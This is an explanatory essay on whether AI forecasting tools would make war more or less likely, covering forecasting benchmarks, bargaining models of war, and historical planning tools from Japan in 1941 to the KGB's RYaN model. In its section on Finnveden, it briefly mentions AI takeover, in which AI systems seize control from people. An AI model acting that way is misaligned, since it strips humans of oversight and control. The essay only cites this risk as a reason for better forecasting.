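# AI Strategic Foresight in the Hands of Reckless or Aggressive Actors

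## What is strategic foresight, and how good is AI at it?

Strategic foresight is the ability to forecast events and rivals' actions, and to compare plans using those forecasts. Governments have long relied on intelligence agencies, planning staffs and wargames for this. In the last few years, they have also been able to use AI systems, mostly large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text, such as ChatGPT). These systems can read hundreds of documents in minutes and estimate the probability of an election result, an invasion or a ceasefire.

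A forecast can help a leader avoid a disaster, but it can also help an aggressive leader choose when to attack, and a reckless one may take a risk because the odds look favorable. Which effect is stronger depends on why wars start, how officials behave, and what AI systems can do.

The word "foresight" covers three jobs. Forecasting events means estimating the probability that something will happen by a given date, such as a central bank cutting rates by the end of June. Warning of attack is narrower and usually harder, because the attacker tries to hide what the analyst wants to predict. When warning fails, the result is strategic surprise, an attack whose occurrence, timing, place or method the victim did not expect in time to respond. Comparing plans means predicting what would happen under each one, such as blockading a port or negotiating instead. A system could be good at one of these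 jobs and poor at the others, and nearly all the public evidence on AI concerns forecasting events.

Strategists also distinguish between three kinds of attack that people often conflate in everyday speech. A first strike is meant to destroy a rival's forces before the rival can use them. The term is used mostly in nuclear strategy, where the obstacle is the rival's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that would survive and could retaliate. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to attack. Israel's raid on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 is the usual example, though historians still argue about what Egypt intended. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later, even if the rival has no plans to attack.

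"First strike" describes an attack's aim, while "preemptive" and "preventive" describe its motive, so one attack can be both a first strike and preventive. They also require different kinds of foresight. Preemption depends on warning, preventive war on a forecast of the balance of power years ahead, and a first strike on a comparison of plans, above all an estimate of how many enemy weapons would survive.

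### How to score a forecast

A single forecast of 70% is hard to fault if the event doesn't happen, because the forecaster also gave a 30% chance of that. Researchers therefore judge forecasters over many questions, partly by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

Useful forecasts also have to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose 20 of 100 border crises end in war. An analyst who gives every crisis a 20% chance of war is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are almost useless because they don't separate one crisis from another. A second analyst gives 20 of the crises an 80% chance, and 16 of those end in war. He gives the other 80 a 5% chance, and 4 of those do. He is also perfectly calibrated, and a leader can use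 his forecasts to identify the crises most likely to end in war.

The Brier score shows the difference. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The first analyst scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 on each of the 20 wars and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 on each of the 80 crises that ended quietly, for an average of 0.16. The second analyst's average is 0.07.

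Squaring the error also rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

### AI against the best human forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary commercial model inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through research in stages. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) asked one such system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system sent out sub-agents, gathered 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, for $8. A competing company's system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and nobody will know the answer until 2040. Measuring accuracy requires many questions that can be settled soon.

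Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a recurring tournament of that sort called FutureEval. In its spring 2026 season, from January 7 to April 15, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15. Each question stayed open to the bots for ninety minutes. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their record on the site and for how clearly they explain themselves, answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. Neither they nor the bots could see the other group's forecasts.

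Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals had not answered, so that a bot could not make the team through luck on the questions both groups answered. It then compared the bots' combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A score of zero means that the two groups did equally well. If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 70%, and it happened, the bots score −15.4.

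| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −1.25 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the shortfall was about 18%.

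It is unclear whether any gap remains. The 95% confidence interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.247. If the two teams were equally good, the professionals would lead by this much or more about a quarter of the time by chance. For summer, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p of 0.935. A two-sided test counts leads in either direction, so the comparable figure for spring is about 0.49. These results don't prove a tie, because the samples are too small to detect a difference this slight.

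The detailed results favor the humans a little more. Metaculus found that the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, though the bots often won by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and led on numerical ones (3.47), but both samples are small. That difference would matter if it held up, since questions about war are mostly yes-or-no. On a leaderboard of individuals, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Using more bots didn't help either, as a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

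ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run in the 2010s. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Tests of the difference gave p = 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, discards what is stale or irrelevant, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it produces a final forecast. On questions from prediction platforms and markets, it also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast,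 which no AI had done before.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The Institute adjusts statistically for the time gap, but it says the adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* strongly criticizes the use of these older forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. Many of the questions were on topics of little use to governments, such as Messi's goal tally. Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Copying is the most serious of these problems for a government, because a system that repeats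 a public price adds nothing that a rival can't look up.

Metaculus's tournament doesn't have the problem of an outdated human baseline, because its professional forecasters answered the same questions as the AI systems in the same weeks, and its results support the same conclusion. On public questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters, and far faster.

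### Two tests closer to war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on February 28, 2026. The models' training had ended before the war began, so its events were not in their training data. The researchers chose eleven moments between February 27 and March 6. For each one, they gave the models earlier news articles and asked for probabilities on questions such as whether Gulf states would become targets or whether natural gas prices would rise. There were 42 questions in all.

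The paper scores forecasts as 1 minus the average distance between the forecast probability and the outcome. The models averaged 0.72, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.50. They did best on economic consequences (0.79) and worst on political signals and on whether the war would cross new thresholds or draw in more countries (0.67 for each).

In the most striking result, all five models gave a probability between 75% and 90% to direct American strikes on Iran on February 27, the day before the attack. This is weaker evidence that AI can provide warning than it appears, because the American buildup was public and one model's working notes cite a press report, from ten days before the war, of a 90% chance of military action. Three of the five models also gave a 60–65% probability to the United States putting sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force, which is hard to reconcile with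 their forecasts of strikes.

The test also has problems. One answer in the paper was supposed to use only news available when the strikes began, but it names Iran's new supreme leader, who was not appointed until March 3, according to the paper's own timeline. Later news seems to have leaked into this answer and may have leaked into others. The researchers also chose the moments and wrote the questions after the crisis had begun, which may have favored models that tend to predict escalation. Finally, unlike the Brier score, the paper's score rewards overconfidence. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the results, and they present the numbers as support for a case study, which is about as much as the numbers can support.

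AI looks much worse in the other test. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to predict escalation in 22 countries. Escalation meant that deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level. The models were given the country's name and the dates, but no news. Nemkova graded them by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that were predicted. Llama scored 0.374 and GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as predicting escalation every time. A simple regression on eleven statistics about recent violence, without the country's name, scored 0.402.

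The models' predictions depended on the country and hardly at all on the month. In the seven countries that the English-language press covers least relative to the violence they suffer, including Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. In the four it covers most by that measure, among them Israel and Iran, GPT-4o predicted no escalations in 120 cases and missed all five that occurred. Giving the models recent counts of violent events made their overall scores worse (0.252 and 0.168), though the regression had richer data, including deaths.

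Both models date from 2024 and neither could search, so the paper is weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. It is still a fair warning about cheap models. A government or militia that put the question to an off-the-shelf model, without the research tools that the tournament bots use, could get a probability based on a stereotype.

### What the questions leave out

Forecasting tournaments need questions with clear answers that will be known soon and that anyone can check. The most important decisions in war can rarely be framed as questions like that.

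The first gap is secrecy and deception. A state preparing an attack hides its orders and plants false signs, while Tesla doesn't disguise its deliveries to fool forecasters. An AI that scores well on questions like Tesla's deliveries won't necessarily score well when someone is trying to deceive it.

Forecasting skill is hard to measure on rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear attack next year at 0.1% and another at 1%. If no attack comes, their Brier scores differ by about 0.0001, which no tournament could detect, yet the second forecaster thinks the danger is ten times greater. Conflict tests get around this by asking about changes in violence that happen often. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026), which sets a similar task in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, escalation followed in 21% of the 310 test cases. Predicting escalation over a fortnight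 in an existing war is useful, but it differs from predicting a war between two states at peace. Forecasts may also be less accurate where the stakes are high. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms found that crowd forecasts generally matched events but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

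Strategic foresight also has to account for the effects of one's own actions. A tournament bot can't change how many cars Tesla delivers, but when a president asks whether a rival will back down, the answer depends partly on what the president does next. Comparing plans requires a forecast for each one, and only the forecast for the plan the president carries out can be scored. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that decision makers have trouble using a probability alone, because they also need to know why something is likely, what would change it, and how the alternatives look. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, expects AI to supply this analysis cheaply. It may, but the tournaments don't test whether it can.

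### Planning systems in military use

Armed forces already use AI for planning, and the best-known system, the Maven Smart System, does something quite different from the tournament bots. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, flags possible targets, helps staff match each target with an available weapon, and passes the proposal to the officer who must approve it. Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. In 2025 NATO bought a version for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

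Most of this is comparing plans in a narrow sense, by working out which weapon to use on which target and in what order. Maven also supports warning, because a map that shows targets will also show tanks gathering near a border. It is not publicly described as forecasting what a rival government will decide. Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded to Scale AI in March 2025, comes closer to comparing plans in the full sense. It is meant to help American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe draft courses of action and test them in simulations. Neither system has a public scoreboard like FutureEval's, so outsiders know least about how accurate AI is at the job armed forces are buying it for.

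### The time of perils

Some people who worry about human extinction are interested in better foresight because of the "time of perils" hypothesis. It holds that existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some equally permanent catastrophe) is unusually high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), and the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity's long-term chances depend heavily on whether the risk does fall. At a risk of 10% per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 35%; at 0.1% it's 99%. Getting through one dangerous decade therefore achieves little unless something then lowers the risk and keeps it low, and better foresight is one candidate. A treaty deals with a danger already identified, whereas a society that forecasts well could catch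 new dangers early as they arise and see which of its own plans would end in disaster. This assumes that the people holding the forecasts want to avoid catastrophe and will act on what they learn.

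## Would better forecasts make war less likely?

Hardly anyone in power wants a catastrophe, so one would probably result from a mistake. Lukas Finnveden uses this idea to argue for better AI forecasting in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He argues that most of the risk of human extinction comes from "unforced errors", and that the same is true of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. His estimate of takeover risk would fall by more than half if he expected people to hold well-calibrated beliefs about it.

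Finnveden's two stated premises about extinction are that the vast majority of powerful people don't want it and that they could stop anyone who does from causing it. The essay adds that many powerful people underestimate the danger of AI takeover. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that leaders who saw a danger clearly would try to avoid it. This premise is the weakest part of the argument, because a leader can dread a catastrophe and still accept a 2% chance of one to beat a rival or stay out of prison.

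The argument is also weaker for war than for extinction. Almost nobody gains from extinction, but some leaders gain from wars, including ones that leave their countries worse off. How many wars forecasts could prevent therefore depends on how many are mistakes.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) points out that war is costly, so both sides would have been better off agreeing to the eventual result without fighting. He asks what stops them from making that deal beforehand.

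Suppose two countries, A and B, both claim a province worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 10. On average, A would get 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it should refuse any smaller share. B would get 40 − 10 = 30, so it should let A have as much as 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both countries than war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which is as wide as the two sides' combined costs of war.

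In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon's proof assumes that there is a true *p*, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide the prize.

Now suppose A believes it has an 80% chance of winning, while B thinks the odds are even. A demands at least 70. B expects 40 from a war, so it offers at most 60. They fight, although both governments are trying to do what is best for their countries. If both received an accurate forecast and trusted it, they would again both accept a deal giving A between 50 and 70.

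Only a large disagreement closes the bargaining range. Here the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 130%, and the extra 30 points exceed the combined costs of 20. If A had put its chances at 65%, it would have demanded only 55, and a deal would still have been possible. Shared forecasts therefore help most when both sides expect the costs of war to be low, because a smaller disagreement is then enough to prevent a deal.

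Planning tools could lower the losses each side expects from war. If AI cut those losses from 10 to 4 for each side, the range of settlements that both prefer to war would shrink from 20 to 8, and disagreements that used to be harmless could start a war. Similarly, in Meirowitz and Morelli's model, where states choose how heavily to arm, outside efforts that indiscriminately make war less destructive raise the probability of conflict.

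### What the forecaster would need to know

Fearon gives three reasons why two countries might disagree about who would win. Leaders may let patriotism inflate their hopes, analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated, or one side may know something that the other doesn't. Fearon sets aside the first two because he wants to explain wars between fully rational states. Yet these are the disagreements AI could reduce most easily. Working out that armies in a similar position have usually lost doesn't require secret information, and the forecasting tournaments test much the same skill.

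Private information is harder to deal with. Two governments could in principle share what they know and avoid a war, but each also wants a good deal. A weak state gains by looking strong, and a strong one may hide its strength so that its attack succeeds. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

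A state that uses AI to estimate a rival's strength and resolve from troop trains, fuel purchases and past behavior doesn't have to rely on the rival's word. This is a good reason to expect AI to help somewhat, though rivals can also use AI to protect their secrets. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, expects better espionage to reduce private information and better defenses against espionage to increase it. He also thinks rapid technological progress would probably give states more secrets worth keeping.

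There may also be a limit to how well anyone can predict war from public facts. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that if uncertainty causes wars, explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. Leaders' offers already account for whatever both sides can see, so war results from something at least one side couldn't see.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how foresight can work both for and against peace. According to Fearon, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because it didn't believe Japan would dare attack. A better Russian forecast might have prevented the war, since most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise.

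But Japan owed its decent odds partly to its own good foresight. Its intelligence service knew Russia's weaknesses in the region well, which helped Japan plan an effective offensive. Japan couldn't use this knowledge to persuade Russia, because revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work. Better intelligence on Japan's side alone made an attack more attractive, but the attack could have been unnecessary if Russia had also been better informed.

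### When a better forecast raises the risk

Two countries can agree on who would win and still go to war, because A may not know how much B wants to avoid fighting. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 60%, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that war would cost B 30 instead of 10, in which case B would give up as much as 90 to avoid it. A can demand 70, which B will accept either way, or demand 90 and risk a war worth 50 to A. The larger demand is worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66 on average, so A demands 70 and there is no war.

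Then A buys a perfectly calibrated forecasting system. Half the time it gives a 60% chance that B's costs are high, and half the time it gives a 20% chance. After a forecast of 20%, A still demands 70. After a forecast of 60%, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, so A demands 90, and B fights 40% of the time. A's better information alone has raised the overall chance of war from zero to 20%.

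A perfect forecast would bring the risk back to zero, because A would know exactly how much B would concede. If A had started with an estimate of 60%, it would have gambled even without a forecast, and a good forecasting system could have reduced the danger. Better information can therefore raise or lower the risk of war, even when the forecasts are honest and accurate.

Other research on uncertainty and war is also mixed. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that divides resources with a rival group of uncertain strength. The government offers enough to guarantee peace when the uncertainty is low, but risks war when it is high. By contrast, Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes work by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who argue that states stay out of wars when the outcome is uncertain, including when they don't know what other countries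 will do. A forecast that resolved this uncertainty would remove a reason for caution.

These findings are compatible because a government may be tempted to push too hard when it doesn't know how much its rival will concede, but may hold back when it doesn't know how a war would turn out. False confidence is a separate danger. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty favors peace when it is justified by the available information, but that leaders and advisers often overestimate how precise their information is.

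### Disputes that forecasts can't settle

Fearon's second explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to honor the terms after it grows stronger. The two sides can fight for this reason even when they agree about the odds and have made no error that a better forecast could correct. A forecast of decline may even give the weakening side a reason to attack before it loses more power.

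The third explanation is that the two sides can't divide what they are fighting over. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was about which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes couldn't share. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or even draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A lottery for a throne would be less destructive than a war, but the loser might fight anyway.

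Cotton-Barratt suggests that AI might also help prevent war by finding compromises that human negotiators miss. This depends more on bargaining skill than on foresight.

### Leaders who gain from fighting

In the examples so far, each government has acted in its country's interest. Fearon also recognizes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He calls such cases very important in practice but leaves them out of his analysis.

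In the original example, both sides know that A has a 60% chance of winning. If A's leader would personally gain 25 from fighting, perhaps through emergency powers or a surge in popularity, war is worth 60 − 10 + 25 = 75 to the leader, but B will give up no more than 70. No deal is possible, and an accurate forecast doesn't help because neither side is mistaken. The same thing happens whenever the leader's private gain is greater than the two countries' combined costs.

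| Situation | Least A's leader will accept | Most B will give up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides know A has a 60% chance | 50 | 70 | Deal possible |
| A believes 80%, B believes 50% | 70 | 60 | War |
| Both know 60%, and A's leader gains 25 from war | 75 | 70 | War |
| The same leader wrongly believes 40%, while B knows 60% | 55 | 70 | Deal possible |

The last row is a problem for the argument that better forecasts make war less likely. In that case, the leader avoids war only because they are too pessimistic about how it would go, and an accurate forecast would lead them to start it.

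Leaders who are about to lose power have a particular reason to gamble on war. Suppose A has only a 30% chance of winning, so that peaceful settlements would give it between 20 and 40, but its leader will be removed from office if A gets less than 50. No settlement that B would accept would keep the leader in office, while a war offers a 30% chance of staying. If losing the war is no worse for the leader than losing office peacefully, fighting is the rational choice, even when the leader has been told that the war will probably fail.

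George Downs and David Rocke call this "gambling for resurrection" in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). They compare citizens and their leaders to an owner and a hired manager, who may take wild risks with the owner's money once dismissal looks likely. In *Risky but Rational* (2009), Hein Goemans and Mark Fey show how political institutions can make war a rational gamble for a leader even when it is a bad one for the country.

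Real cases are harder to classify because selfish leaders also make mistakes. Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis, is a standard example of leaders seeking a victory to stay in power. But it also expected Britain not to fight for the islands. A good forecast of Britain's response might have stopped the invasion, whatever the government's motives, because selfish leaders don't want to lose either.

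Who sees the forecast also matters. If the public and the opposition know that a war has a 70% chance of failing, the leader may get less political benefit from starting it. Finnveden suggests that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need access to powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Cotton-Barratt hopes that AI will help voters hold leaders to account, but he warns that dictators might come to expect AI to let them rule without other people's support. They would then have less reason to care that a war was unpopular.

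The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more general danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A "Type-2a" vulnerability exists when a technology gives powerful actors the ability to devastate civilization and weak global governance leaves them with an incentive to do it. One of his examples is a world in which a nuclear first strike would reliably succeed. Even if both sides preferred peace, each would have reason to strike first.

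Leaders in this position could knowingly cause a disaster without being unusually selfish or making an error. A forecast delivered during the crisis would probably come too late to help. Foresight would be more useful years earlier, when governments could still agree not to build the weapons that create the incentive.

### Do states fight less when they can watch each other?

No one has measured the effect of AI forecasting on war, but spy satellites offer a partial comparison. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke (2021) studied military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010 and found that countries with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be the target of an attack in a major dispute. They write in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and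 existing rivalries.

This is encouraging, but countries don't acquire satellites at random. Most of those that had them before 2000 also had nuclear weapons, which by themselves discourage attacks. Statistical controls can reduce this kind of problem without removing it. The finding also covers only whether countries are attacked, not whether having satellites makes them more willing to attack others.

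Early and Gartzke's explanation for the result gives another reason for caution about AI. Countries know that satellites are overhead, and hiding an army from them is hard. A would-be attacker therefore knows that it has lost the advantage of surprise and may prefer to negotiate. But when a country learns from a spy about a gap in its enemy's defenses, it is tempted to save the secret for an attack, because the enemy will close the gap if the secret is revealed. A confidential AI forecast of where a rival is weakest looks much more like the spy's secret than the satellite photograph.

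Historians have found both effects in the Cold War. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented information about each other and allowed them to be less belligerent. In the best-known case, satellite photographs helped show in 1961 that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared. But Aaron Bateman uses newly declassified documents to show that reconnaissance satellites were also part of an American effort to gain a military advantage over the Soviet Union (summarized in the Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear*, 2024).

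Being watched doesn't always stop an attacker. Weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Gartzke and Early wrote in Good Authority that without surprise, Russia would need an invasion so large that it "could give Putin pause." Russia invaded anyway, but in a later article they argued that satellites still made aggression less useful because Ukrainian forces could see where Russia was preparing to strike. One war can't refute a finding about averages, but this one shows that a country can be attacked despite excellent warning.

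States can also respond to better surveillance by making themselves harder to assess. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that begin with no secrets. Each decides how much to spend on its military and then bargains with the other. In the model, each state has an incentive to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

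The argument is roughly that a state's bargaining power in peacetime negotiations depends on how strong its rival thinks it is. If the rival were sure of the state's strength and certain to make a deal, the state could secretly spend less on weapons and get the same terms. The rival would expect this and stop being sure. The states therefore arm unpredictably, and sometimes they misjudge each other and fight. In the model, states create uncertainty for their own benefit, so they would have reason to create more if AI began to reduce it.

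In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), peace prevails when military buildups are perfectly visible, because the threat of a preventive war deters states from starting them. But when a state might be able to arm without detection, its rival may attack even without conclusive evidence that it is doing so. If an AI system gave a 60% chance that a country was hiding a weapons program, that country's rivals would still lack conclusive evidence, but they might attack anyway.

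## What have planning tools done to earlier decisions for war?

Leaders used wargames, statistical reports and computer models long before language models existed, and historians know something about how they used the results. The cases below run from Japan's decision to fight the United States in 1941 to the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Some of the tools added to their users' fear or confidence, while others produced sound warnings that leaders went ahead despite.

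### Japan, 1941

In the autumn of 1940 the Japanese government opened the Total War Research Institute, a school to teach promising officials, officers and company employees how to run a country at war. In the summer of 1941 its first class, about 35 people mostly in their thirties, formed a mock cabinet. They used figures from their own ministries and companies to work out what would happen if Japan seized the oil of the Dutch East Indies and ended up at war with the United States.

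The trainees concluded that Japan would win the early battles and lose the war. Capturing the oil fields wouldn't be enough, because ships had to carry the oil home and the enemy would sink them faster than Japan could build them. They expected a long war that would exhaust Japan and eventually bring the Soviet Union in against it. They were right about most of what happened, but they didn't foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor or the atomic bomb.

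In late August they presented the study to the real cabinet. According to the writer Naoki Inose, who interviewed surviving trainees for a 1983 book, War Minister Hideki Tojo answered that real wars don't go the way they're planned on paper. He said Japan hadn't expected to beat Russia in 1904, but it had won. Tojo became prime minister in October, and Japan attacked in December.

The study had no visible effect, and it may not have told the leaders much new. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had already warned the previous prime minister that he could promise only six months or a year of success. But the United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, so the leaders were weighing probable defeat in a war against a steady loss of strength without one. They also had a more reassuring forecast from navy planners, who estimated that shipping losses would level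 off after the first year of war. The government used the planners' figures to argue that Japan could keep fighting. Losses actually rose by more than half in 1943 and roughly doubled in 1944.

### Vietnam

In the 1960s the Pentagon ran a series of wargames on Vietnam called SIGMA. Teams of officials and officers played the governments involved and responded to each other's moves. The participants in SIGMA II, in September 1964, included McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief and a leading advocate of bombing.

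In the game, bombing North Vietnam didn't stop it from supporting the insurgents in the South, and the American side was soon sending ground troops. A few weeks later Under Secretary of State George Ball cited the result in a long memo against escalation. He pointed out that North Vietnam could increase its support for the insurgents even if American aircraft hit everything on the military's target list. Johnson read the memo in early 1965. In March he began sustained bombing and sent the first Marine combat units. By 1969 the United States had more than 540,000 troops in Vietnam.

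SIGMA II looks good in hindsight, but officials had some reason to doubt it at the time. A wargame follows one of many possible paths, and that path depends heavily on who plays the enemy, so anyone who disliked the result could say that the team playing Hanoi had been too stubborn. A wargame also doesn't produce a probability that anyone can score, and the Pentagon had no record of how often its games had correctly predicted events.

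The other Vietnam tool was the Hamlet Evaluation System. From January 1967, American advisers used it to rate more than 12,000 hamlets every month on eighteen indicators of security and development. A computer turned the ratings into grades from A to E, with a separate category for hamlets under enemy control. According to these grades, about two-thirds of South Vietnam's population lived in relatively secure areas at the end of 1967. The figure fit the Johnson administration's public message at the time that the war was going well. On January 30 and 31, 1968, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet offensive.

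Many advisers spoke little Vietnamese, depended on local officials for information and had an interest in showing progress. Political scientists still use the data to study where violence occurred, but a hamlet's grade couldn't show whether North Vietnam would give up, which was what Washington needed to know. The system also came too late to influence the decision to go to war, though it helped officials defend the war once they were fighting it.

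Harry Summers, an army colonel, recorded a joke about this way of thinking in *On Strategy* (1982). In the joke, officials in 1969 enter data on the population, industrial output, tanks and aircraft of the United States and North Vietnam into a Pentagon computer and ask when America will win. The computer answers, "You won in 1964."

### The KGB's index of power

A decade later the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had a computer model with much the same kind of inputs. The model was part of RYaN, an effort to detect an American first strike before it came, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Most of what the public knows about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015.

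According to the review, the KGB began using the model in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date, partly with classified figures on the Soviet Union's own budget, labor force and currency reserves. The model rated Soviet power as a single number, on a scale where American power was always 100.

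| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant to the KGB's specialists |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's actual score by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out passage also mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score crossing that threshold, but the deletions hide the source of this claim. The Board found no evidence that Soviet war plans depended on the model. It also couldn't tell how much the monthly reports influenced the Politburo, the committee that ran the country, though it suspected that the model appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

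A score of 45 may have been a fair estimate of Soviet strength, but the KGB's interpretation of it was flawed. Its analysts assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union, and data on strength couldn't test that assumption. Earlier history was evidence against it, since the United States didn't attack while it had the only nuclear weapons, which it did until 1949, or while it had a far larger arsenal than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s.

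The thresholds also made the Soviet Union look more exposed than it was. American analysts later ran their own simulations of a surprise attack and estimated that Soviet forces could have answered with about 1,500 nuclear warheads, roughly a quarter of the 6,100 their war aims required. That was a serious shortfall for a general with a list of targets to destroy, but 1,500 warheads should have deterred any American president who was considering a first strike.

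### The search for warning signs

The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for direct signs of an attack. In February 1983 it sent its stations in NATO countries a standing assignment to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. The officers had to watch fallout shelters, blood supplies and the activities of church leaders, among other things (National Security Archive, 2018). Other instructions covered gold movements on Wall Street and sales of rare paintings.

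By 1986 the catalogue had grown to 292 indicators, including how full the White House parking lot was. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the catalogue using files from the Stasi, East Germany's security service.

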